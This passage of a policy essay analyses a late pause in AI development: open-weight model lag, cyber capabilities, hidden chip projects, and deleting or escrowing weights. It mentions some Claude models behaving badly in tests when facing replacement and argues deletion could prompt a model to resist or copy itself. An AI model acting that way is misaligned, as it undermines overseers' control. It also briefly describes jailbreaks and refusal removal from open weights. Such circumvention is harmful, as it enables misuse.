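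It also would not make sense to scale the figure up and conclude that a two-year ban on training would gain only a month or two. A short delay to a training run slows progress only a little because the run soon takes place and uses everything researchers learned in the meantime. Under a long ban, the run does not take place, so the better methods accumulate unused, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Like Karnofsky, they warn that progress could be very fast once the limit ended or someone broke it. They still think the time gained is usually worth it, and would prefer rules that also slow the search for better methods.

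Waiting periods avoid some of that build-up because training continues. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a developer file a short digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The post also quotes a stricter proposal from the AI Futures Project to allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.

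Neither rule would restrict existing models for long during a pause. Anthropic's newest models would complete a 14-day wait almost at once, and nine months into a two-year pause, every model trained before the pause would be old enough. To keep existing models out of capabilities research, a late pause would need to ban that use outright. Inspectors would then have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research and ordinary programming, which often involve the same code and chips.

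## The measured lag of open-weight models

Restrictions on closed developers don't stop other developers from publishing weights. The best open-weight models of late 2026 trail the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months, depending on what is tested and who tests it. If a closed model has just passed the danger threshold, governments have about that long before anyone can download an equally dangerous one.

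### How researchers measure the lag

The usual method is to take an open model's score on some test and count the days since a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to an index that combines many tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

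A lag measured this way grows by a day every day, then drops when a better open model comes out. If releases are three months apart and each model is two months behind when released, the lag varies between two and five months. Two careful researchers can therefore get quite different answers just by measuring in different weeks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses its own tasks. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) estimates each model's ability from many tasks of varying difficulty, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, enough to raise a 50% success rate to about 91%. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

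The UK institute's results for GLM-5.2 are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the model 4 months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks and nearly 7 months behind on simulated networks. AISI trusts the second figure less because AISI has fewer networks than tasks.

Epoch AI has published several estimates of the lag, listed in its *Open-weight models*. The newest is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* gives a personal judgement instead of a calculation.

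| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3, overall ability | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |
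| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall ability | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, overall ability | About 6 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. AISI found that the hacking lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate is at the top of AISI's new range. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. Differences of a month or two may be mostly noise. For example, Epoch AI gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3, which is wider than the average gap of 8 points between open and closed models.

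The last two rows matter more for a pause. In early December, the leading American open model, Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese leader. An agreement that covered only American developers would therefore leave out the open models closest to the frontier.

### Why the true lag may be longer or shorter

Benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, on purpose or by accident, and they can tune a model for the kinds of tasks that tests contain. Across 17 benchmarks examined around mid-2026, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

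CAISI's results for programming fit this pattern. On a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Claude Mythos Preview 90%. On a test that CAISI wrote and kept private, they scored 42% and 80%. The private test may be harder. But Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, and CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

Models that differ in ability can also score about the same on easy tests. GLM-5.2 scored 91% and Mythos Preview 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but those scores are very little evidence of which is the better scientist. Mowshowitz adds that Moonshot measured Kimi K3 at maximum effort, where it typically used far more tokens than rival models on similar tasks. He expects it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks.

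The gap in practical use between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its money.

Other errors can instead make open models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Some testers also run open models through outside companies, and small faults in those companies' setups can lower the scores.

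For criminals, the lag may be much shorter than any of these figures. CAISI and AISI tested the closed models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but most criminals cannot get that version. They must choose between a closed model that blocks many of their requests and an open model that blocks few, and the open model may already be more useful to them.

Developers also have private models that nobody outside the company has tested. If one of these models passes the danger threshold two months before its public release, open models will take two months longer than the published lag to match it. But governments can use those extra months only if the developer tells them about the model.

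### What the leading open models can do

In July 2026, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack called The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. On a test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

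Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone gives it a way in. At that rate, an attacker who tried 20 such networks would have about an 88% chance of taking over at least one. AISI estimates that one attempt at the simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it resembled.

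Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August. The security company Irregular found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on a more realistic problem. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them. The model used these fixes to work out how to attack six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal passwords.

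Researchers disagree about whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) says that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". But if GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind closed models when it came out in August, it matched those from January or February, before Mythos Preview. The paper and the lag estimate could both be right, since a model can build complete attacks but do so less reliably than Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and benefits if customers and governments are wary of Z.AI.

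The finding that simple techniques can get past GLM-5.3's safeguards is easier to accept. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an attack when the request did not mention a malicious purpose.

All these hacking results predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the best open model of December may be better.

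There is much less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. But CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so it measured how readily the model answers rather than its skill in biology.

Overall ability is a rough guide to skill in biology. Amazon Ergo scores about as high on Raschka's index as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic treated as able to help synthesize existing chemical and biological weapons. If skill in biology keeps pace with overall ability, a model at that level has been free to download since 1 December, and Kimi K3.1 Pro since November. Skill in biology may lag, because distillation passes on little about subjects the original model refuses to discuss, and developers can leave dangerous material out of the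 training data. Someone should test the models directly, since a pause meant to keep such help scarce would come too late if that help is already public.

### How much time a late pause has

Suppose the lag is six months and a closed model passes the danger threshold in January. If nothing changes, an open model passes it in July.

| Start of the pause | Who has to stop | What happens to open weights |
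|---|---|---|
| April | Everyone | Open developers stop about three months short of the threshold |
| September | Everyone | Dangerous weights have been public since July, and the pause cannot recall them |
| April | Closed leaders only | Dangerous weights still come out, in July or somewhat later |

The lag is therefore the time available for a late pause, and governments would lose part of it before they could act. If testers needed until March to establish that the January model was dangerous, four of the six months would be left, or only one month if the lag were three months. Governments could hardly negotiate an agreement in one month, but with a conditional pause they could settle the terms in advance and then wait only for the trigger.

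A ban on training could also miss a finished model whose weights have not yet been published. Moonshot released Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A training-only moratorium that began during either period would have left the company free to publish. To stop dangerous open weights, an agreement has to forbid publication as well as training.

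The third row of the table may be the most likely outcome if governments build on existing rules. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models does not so far cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Stopping only the leading developers might still slow the open ones. Open developers learn from the leaders' published research and from their models' answers, and they would have less of both. At the rate implied by Epoch AI's figures, open models close a gap of 8 points in four months. If having less to learn from halved their speed, they would need eight months. That delay would be useful, but the open weights would still eventually be released, and the delay would be shorter if the closed models stayed in service.

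The measured lag is also an uncertain guide to how long open models will take to reach the next level of capability, which is what a government needs to know. It covers only levels they have already reached. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the big jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Small open developers might lack the chips to match that jump, though a capability is often easier to reproduce once developers know it is possible.

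GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If open models take four to seven months to match its hacking ability, one will do so between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A pause meant to keep that ability out of open-weight models would have to cover their developers by the spring. This takes OpenAI's Critical rating as the threshold, which a government might well set higher or lower.

Mowshowitz notes that the lag covers more progress than it used to because AI is advancing faster and "the months are denser now". A six-month lag therefore leaves open models further behind in ability than it did in 2025. The wider gap helps defenders who have access to the best closed models, but it doesn't give governments more time to agree on a pause.

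### Why nobody can take a release back

Like Meta after the LLaMA leak, a developer that publishes weights cannot get the copies back and permanently loses the ability to monitor or ban users. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals. They can fine-tune it on examples in which it complies, or use abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and deletes it from the weights. CAISI tried to get past the safeguards only with prompts, not with these methods, so it calls its results a lower bound on the ease of misuse.

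Anyone can keep improving public weights during a pause, and inspectors have no developer to visit. The hardware needed to run a model of a given capability also becomes easier to find. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models within a year or less. If methods kept improving during a two-year pause, a model as capable as the open models of 2026 might no longer need a server.

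### Safeguards that survive release

The most durable safeguard found so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. These models did much worse on tests of the subject but no worse on unrelated tests. They still resisted relearning the material after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood.

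That is encouraging but not a guarantee. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 12 billion billion operations, which a single AI chip doing 400 trillion a second would finish in about nine hours. A well-funded group could afford far more training, though it would also have to collect the right text. The researchers found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model that can search scientific papers may recover much of what the filter removed.

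Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing how to make a virus more transmissible. But finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as writing good software, so it would be difficult to filter out hacking ability without making the model worse at programming.

Another approach trains the model to resist later changes. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated fine-tuning attacks during training, and reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of further training. Later that year, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues broke this defence and a similar one with fairly small changes to the attack. They concluded that it is very hard even to test whether such a safeguard is durable. A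 developer who relied on one when releasing a model's weights could not recall them if the test was wrong.

Developers have to filter the data before the long first stage of training. A late pause would forbid that stage, so they could not rebuild an existing model on filtered data. Governments that want open models trained on filtered data need to require them before a pause begins, or exempt retraining at the same level of ability.

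Before publishing a model, developers can also fine-tune a copy for harm and measure how dangerous it becomes. This test can show that the developer should not publish the model, though it does not make the model safer. Z.AI's two-week delay gave it time to run a test like this, but Fasano and colleagues' results suggest that the safeguards were still weak when Z.AI released the weights.

### The case for open release

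AISI lists several advantages of open weights: users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and pay only for computing, and no company can change or withdraw the model. The last advantage looks more important after June 2026, when a government order cut off all users of Claude Fable 5. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, also needs access to weights.

Defenders also use open models. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because hospitals can't change tactics in a week as criminals can. The Firefox result supports Papadatos, since users were still exposed after Mozilla had written the fixes.

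Many supporters of openness argue that a release often adds little risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a search engine, a jailbroken closed model or an earlier open one, publishing another model changes little. This seems right for most releases, and critics exaggerate the danger when they count everything a new model can do instead of what it adds. Kimi K3, for example, was well behind closed models that the public could already use.

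The argument is much weaker for the first open model past the danger threshold, which by definition offers something that was not freely available before. It also gets weaker during a late pause. If governments lock away the dangerous closed models, an equally capable open model is no longer a small addition to what criminals can already get, and may be the only such model available to them.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the cost of reaching any given ability falls so fast that stopping dangerous abilities from spreading would take ever more intrusive controls. She would rather accept that they will spread and use the time before they become widely available to prepare defences.

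The months after Mythos Preview were a fair test of this idea. Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out in August. That is a lot for four months, though flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. In biology, where defences take longer to build, a lag of three to seven months would help much less. Toner's argument therefore works best for hacking, and for biology it is closer to an argument for making the lag longer.

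A pause agreement could allow developers to publish open models well below the danger threshold instead of banning open models altogether, which would keep most of their benefits. The limit would need a margin for later enhancement, and Davidson and colleagues' results suggest that this margin should be at least a factor of five in training compute.

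## Forecasts of development outside the pause

Even if every open-weight developer stopped, a state or company outside the pause could train a dangerous model and keep it private. China's participation matters most because its companies are the closest behind the American ones. If China joined, the main worry would be a secret project with far fewer chips.

### The American lead over China

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay criticising the AI Futures Project's plan, gives a guess of about 8 months, and its author is unsure whether the lead will grow or shrink.

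Published tests suggest a slightly shorter lead. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their measured lag of two to seven months is roughly the gap between released American and Chinese models. The tests leave out unreleased American models, which may explain some of the difference.

These figures matter most if the United States pauses alone, because a Chinese company's model could then pass the danger threshold about that long after the leading American model did.

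A shortage of chips would probably not prevent this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power based on Nvidia's H100 chip) into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Barnett's higher figure for training a frontier model is 100,000 chips. Chinese companies have to divide their chips among many uses, but they seem to have enough to match an existing American model eventually.

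China might also see little reason to join a pause. The essay on *AI 2040* points out that China leads in batteries, drones and industrial robots, so its leaders may not believe that being a few months behind in AI threatens them. One of *AI 2040*'s authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but both countries would have to want a deal at the same time.

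### How many chips a project could hide

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since nobody is likely to have gathered all the missing chips in one place.

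A cluster of 100,000 chips would be hard to hide. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, and they cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly check all of them. However, the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity, so a determined state might power a hidden site without using the public grid.

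Hiding a project gets easier as training methods improve. If the computing power needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years, which would draw about 14 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that nobody can rule out hidden sites of either size with full confidence.

Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they often leave no formal records. Barnett also warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, and long negotiations would give them time. Location verification, which lets regulators check where a chip is, could help. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) introduces a study of these methods by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Barnett wants governments to require location tracking on the next generation of chips, but that would not help regulators find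 chips that smugglers have already moved.

### Covert projects in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, but the AI Futures Project intends its account of what would follow as a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make their deal in 2029 and move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. *Introducing Plan A* explains why the group thinks the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors would trace most of the others through customer records from companies such as Nvidia. New chips are easier to control because only a few factories make them.

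The group then assumes that China hides the remaining 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly, and gain a decisive advantage. This is mainly because the project would have much less computing power than the rest of the world. In one version of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The rest of the world therefore has 200 times as much computing power for research.

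However, matching an existing dangerous model is much easier than reaching an intelligence explosion. The 500,000 hidden chips are five times Barnett's higher figure for training a frontier model. A covert project that knew the methods and gathered a fifth of these chips in one place could train a model about as good as today's best almost immediately. Models in 2029 will probably take more computing power to train, but the estimate gives no reason to think that matching them would take a decade.

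The share that China could hide is also uncertain. The group's 80% range is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, assuming China starts a year before the deal and the United States enforces it competently. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and are still very unsure. The million missing chips in *How to Catch a GPU* would be about 5% of all chips, more than three times the 1.5% in the scenario. That figure relies on public information, though, and intelligence agencies could presumably find more.

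Critics have also questioned whether the deal would hold. Friedman argues that each side would have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, and that many of the verification systems do not exist yet. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a huge stock of chips would build up in monitored data centres. If the deal collapsed, developers could use them all for AI research at once and set off a much faster intelligence explosion than would otherwise have happened.

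Under the plan, each country would put its data centres where the other can destroy them. American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular messages from the other country. Forethought doubts that either country could detect a violation quickly and reliably enough for this to work. The essay on *AI 2040* adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way.

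### How better algorithms close the gap

A hidden project with too few chips can wait for better training methods. If it has a share s of the computing power it needs, and algorithmic progress cuts that need by a factor of g each year, it will have enough after

ln(1/s) / ln(g) years

The table applies this to Barnett's range of 3 to 60 times a year, with 10 as a middle case.

| Share of the computing power needed | 3 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
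|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |

The rate of progress matters more here than the number of hidden chips. If progress cuts the computing power a project needs by a factor of 60 each year, even a project that starts with a thousandth of what it needs will have enough before a two-year pause ends, whereas at a factor of 3, a project that starts with a tenth will fall just short.

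Carlsmith uses a slow-end estimate from Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, a project with a hundredth of the computing power it needs would catch up in about four and a half years. The 95% range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, so catching up could take 2.8 to 7.8 years.

A hidden project could also make up for some of its missing chips by training for longer. Suppose the original training run took three months, and the compute needed to match its result falls by a factor of 3 each year. A project with a hundredth of the chips could start a three-month run after 4.2 years and finish after 4.4. If it trained for a year instead, it could start after 2.9 years and finish after 3.9. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 60 each year, the project would finish sooner by waiting until it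 could do a three-month run.

These calculations assume that small projects benefit fully from algorithmic progress, which may well be too pessimistic. Some improvements save a lot of computing power only in very large training runs, so they do little for a project with few chips. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* says, without giving a source, that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If half of it did, a small project would need about twice as long as calculated.

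### How limits on research would help

Barnett thinks governments would probably need some limits on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Limits that halve the pace of algorithmic progress would double the time a hidden project needs. The table shows this for a project with a hundredth of the computing power it needs.

| Progress without limits | No limits | Pace cut by half | Pace cut by three quarters |
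|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | 16.8 years |
| 10 times a year | 2.0 years | 4.0 years | 8.0 years |
| 60 times a year | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 4.5 years |

Chip controls would probably slow research too, because researchers need chips for their experiments. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause that significantly reduces both AI capabilities research and the computing power available for it. A moratorium on training alone would slow progress much less.

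Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible methods, some for finding secret projects and others for monitoring known research organisations or checking how they use their chips. The methods are ranked by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so the ranking is little evidence of how well they would work against a state.

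Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce such limits fairly well at home, as governments already do with research on chemical and biological weapons. He is much less confident that one country could check whether another was complying. The surveillance needed to rule out secret research would also be frightening. He guesses that a large coalition could prevent the development of potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

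The plan in *AI 2040* deals with this problem by getting most of its progress from more chips instead of better algorithms, because a covert project can copy a published method but not a data centre. Some commenters wanted the plan to go further and stop researchers from sharing discoveries. One of its authors was open to this but worried that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

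Safety work can also leak useful methods. Carlsmith notes that if an international body had to approve each new model, its staff would need to see sensitive details of how the developer built it. A participant with a secret project could pass those details on. A pause that allowed no new models would avoid this leak but give up a way of safely resuming development.

### What changes if the pause comes late

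A late pause gives a non-participant several advantages that an early pause would not. It knows that the dangerous ability is possible and roughly what kind of model has it, so it wastes less effort on methods that do not work. It can train on the answers of any model still in service. It may also have access to AI that speeds up its research, through an open-weight model, a stolen model or an account with an American company.

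In this example, the project has a hundredth of the computing power it needs, and algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year. Suppose also that copying from existing models cuts the required computing power to a third, and that AI help doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. These last two figures are invented.

| Situation | Time until the project has enough computing power |
|---|---|
| Early pause, with neither advantage | 4.2 years |
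| Late pause, with copying only | 3.2 years |
| Late pause, with AI help only | 2.1 years |
| Late pause, with both | 1.6 years |

The doubling is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic, but a small secret project might gain less because it would have fewer chips and weaker models. If the AI help raised the pace by only 20%, the project would need 2.7 years with both advantages.

Participants could stop new copying by withdrawing the dangerous models from service, but they cannot make anyone forget that the ability is possible.

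One advantage of a late pause is that participants might still have a model comparable to one developed by a hidden project. If a hidden project succeeded during an early pause, it would have the only dangerous model in the world. Participants in a late pause could use their model to find software flaws or defend against attacks. That would limit what the hidden project gained, at least in hacking, but would help much less against a biological weapon.

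### Whether rivals would hold back

These forecasts describe what a non-participant could do, but a rival that feared catastrophe might choose not to do it. Carlsmith argues that the AI race may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does better to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. People often describe the race instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better to race whatever the other does.

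The difference depends on how countries value the possible outcomes. In Carlsmith's figures from earlier, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both hold back. Suppose, with invented values, that you value a future led by your country at 1, a future led by its rival at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both race, each is equally likely to finish first.

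| Your country's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Race | 0.50 | 0.35 |

On these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 46% likely to do the same. Inspections can therefore be useful even when they are far from perfect, because they only have to raise each side's confidence to that level. Carlsmith also points out that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a country that announces that its rival will surely race gives the rival a reason to race.

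The argument fails if one side does not believe in the danger. Suppose a country's leaders think winning the race carries only a 10% chance of extinction. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 0.9 to them, more than a shared future could be worth even with no risk. Carlsmith acknowledges that some leaders may race regardless.

A late pause could make restraint more or less stable. Visibly dangerous models may persuade doubtful leaders that the risk is real. But the race would be closer to its end, so cheaters would benefit sooner and inspectors would have less time to catch them.

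Fear of catastrophe also does much less to stop a state from matching an existing model. If Americans have run a model for a year without losing control of it, Chinese leaders have little reason to think that training a similar one would cause extinction, and they might reasonably want one for defence. Carlsmith's argument is therefore better evidence that states would refrain from building superintelligence than that they would stay behind the current frontier.

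### Pauses built on breakout time

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was meant to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. A proposal from September 2026 would apply this idea to AI. Governments would set the limit on permitted models low enough that even a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from a model at the limit to gravely dangerous AI. Under the proposal, AI is gravely dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out a biological attack.

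The target is longer than Iran's because AI progress is harder to predict. A better AI model can help build the next one, whereas having half the enriched uranium for a bomb does not help a country make the rest. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous model may therefore be faster than going from 60% to 80%. The proposal aims for two to three years so that the actual time will be at least one year, which would give governments time to find the project and respond.

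Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting fewer chips or weaker models. In the proposal's illustration, allowing GPT-6 with a given number of chips might be about as safe as allowing the weaker Claude Fable 5 with twice as many. If someone published a better training method, the limits would become stricter to compensate.

The chip limits might have to be very strict. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. A breakout time of two years would require limiting every hidden project to about 11,000 chips if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 each year, 1,000 at a factor of 10, or 28 at a factor of 60. Inspectors might find most clusters of 11,000 chips, but they have little chance of finding every cluster of 28.

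The idea has problems in a late pause because anyone who already has the weights of a dangerous model has no breakout time left. Everyone else can start from the best open-weight model, which governments cannot take back. The proposal's author thought in September that AI was one to two years from improving itself without human help. A pause at that month's frontier would therefore already have missed the two- to three-year target unless governments also cut the supply of chips or got rid of some of the newest models.

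## Proposals to delete, escrow or jointly hold weights

Limits on chips and training don't affect weights that already exist, so a late pause may have to deal with those directly. Governments could order developers to destroy the weights, lock them away so that no one party can run them alone, give them to an international body, or leave them where they are and monitor their use. Destruction is the hardest of these to prove, although it sounds the safest.

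### Deletion

To delete a model, a developer has to find every copy, including backups, checkpoints and the variants it made for testing. If there are 1,000 copies and the staff have a 99.9% chance of erasing each one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one survives. An honest developer could therefore fail to delete the model without knowing it.

Convincing a rival state that every copy of the weights has been deleted is much harder, and Barnett calls it an unsolved problem. Even if tamper-proof logs covered all of training, someone could have extracted the weights through a side-channel attack, which infers secret data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. A thief may also have taken a copy before inspections began, in which case the developer could sincerely but wrongly declare that it had deleted everything.

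Inspections do little to show whether a developer has kept a copy of the weights, because a copy fits on a portable drive. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a cluster of 100,000 chips, and inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding it. A clean inspection cuts the rival's estimate to 2.4%. If the rival suspects a hidden drive instead, and inspectors would have a 5% chance of finding it, the estimate falls only from 20% to 19%.

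Deletion can still be worthwhile without proof that every copy is gone. If a developer erases nearly all its copies, thieves have fewer places to look, and customers cannot misuse a model that is no longer running. The lack of proof matters most in an agreement between rival states, because each would fear being the only one to comply. If the United States deleted its dangerous models and China secretly kept one, China would gain an advantage.

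Deletion also leaves behind the knowledge of how to build the model. The developer would still have its code, its data and staff who had done it before, so it could probably train a replacement faster than the original. But training would again require a large cluster, which inspectors have a good chance of finding, whereas a finished model runs on about eight chips. This obstacle shrinks as training methods improve.

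None of this helps once an equally capable model is free to download.

### The case against deleting

The main drawback of deletion is that safety researchers lose the system they most need to study. Access to that system is the chief advantage of pausing late, and a developer that deleted its best model on the first day of the pause would lose that advantage.

Waiting a year before deleting the model might avoid most of this loss. The table adds deletion to the invented example that compared early and late pauses. In that example, a late pause cut the launch risk by 3 points in its first year and by 1 point a year after that. The hazard during the pause was 1.1 points a year, 1 point of which came from existing models. The table assumes that later research goes equally well without the model.

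| Policy | Net gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Early pause | 4.5 points |
| Late pause, models kept | 1.5 points |
| Late pause, models deleted at once | 4.5 points |
| Late pause, models deleted after a year | 5.5 points |
| The same, but half the added hazard remains | 3.5 points |

Deleting the weights after a year does best if it removes the whole hazard, which it would not do if someone stole a copy during that year. The result also depends on how deletion affects later research. If deletion halved the pace of that research, the 5.5 points would fall to 3.5.

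If a dangerous model were deleted, defenders would lose a tool for finding software flaws, and the countries that deleted it could not use it against a non-participant that later built one. Investigators might also want to rerun a model after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face to find out why it acted as it did.

Some people object to deletion for the model's sake. In November 2025, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It did so partly because some users value particular models and researchers can still learn from old ones. Some Claude models had also behaved badly in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement, and a promise of preservation might make this less likely. More speculatively, Anthropic said that the models might have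 interests that matter morally.

Nobody knows whether AI models have experiences, but a model that acts to avoid deletion is dangerous either way. A pause that required deletion would give such a model more reason to resist or to copy itself, just when researchers were trying to study it. An order to delete would also force Anthropic to break its promise to keep old models. Locking the weights away would not, because the promise doesn't require Anthropic to keep the models running.

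### Divided keys

Escrow means placing weights with a third party, or under divided keys, so that no single holder can run them. In the simplest version, which needs no new technology, the developer encrypts the weights, puts them on a drive in a guarded vault and divides the key among several holders.

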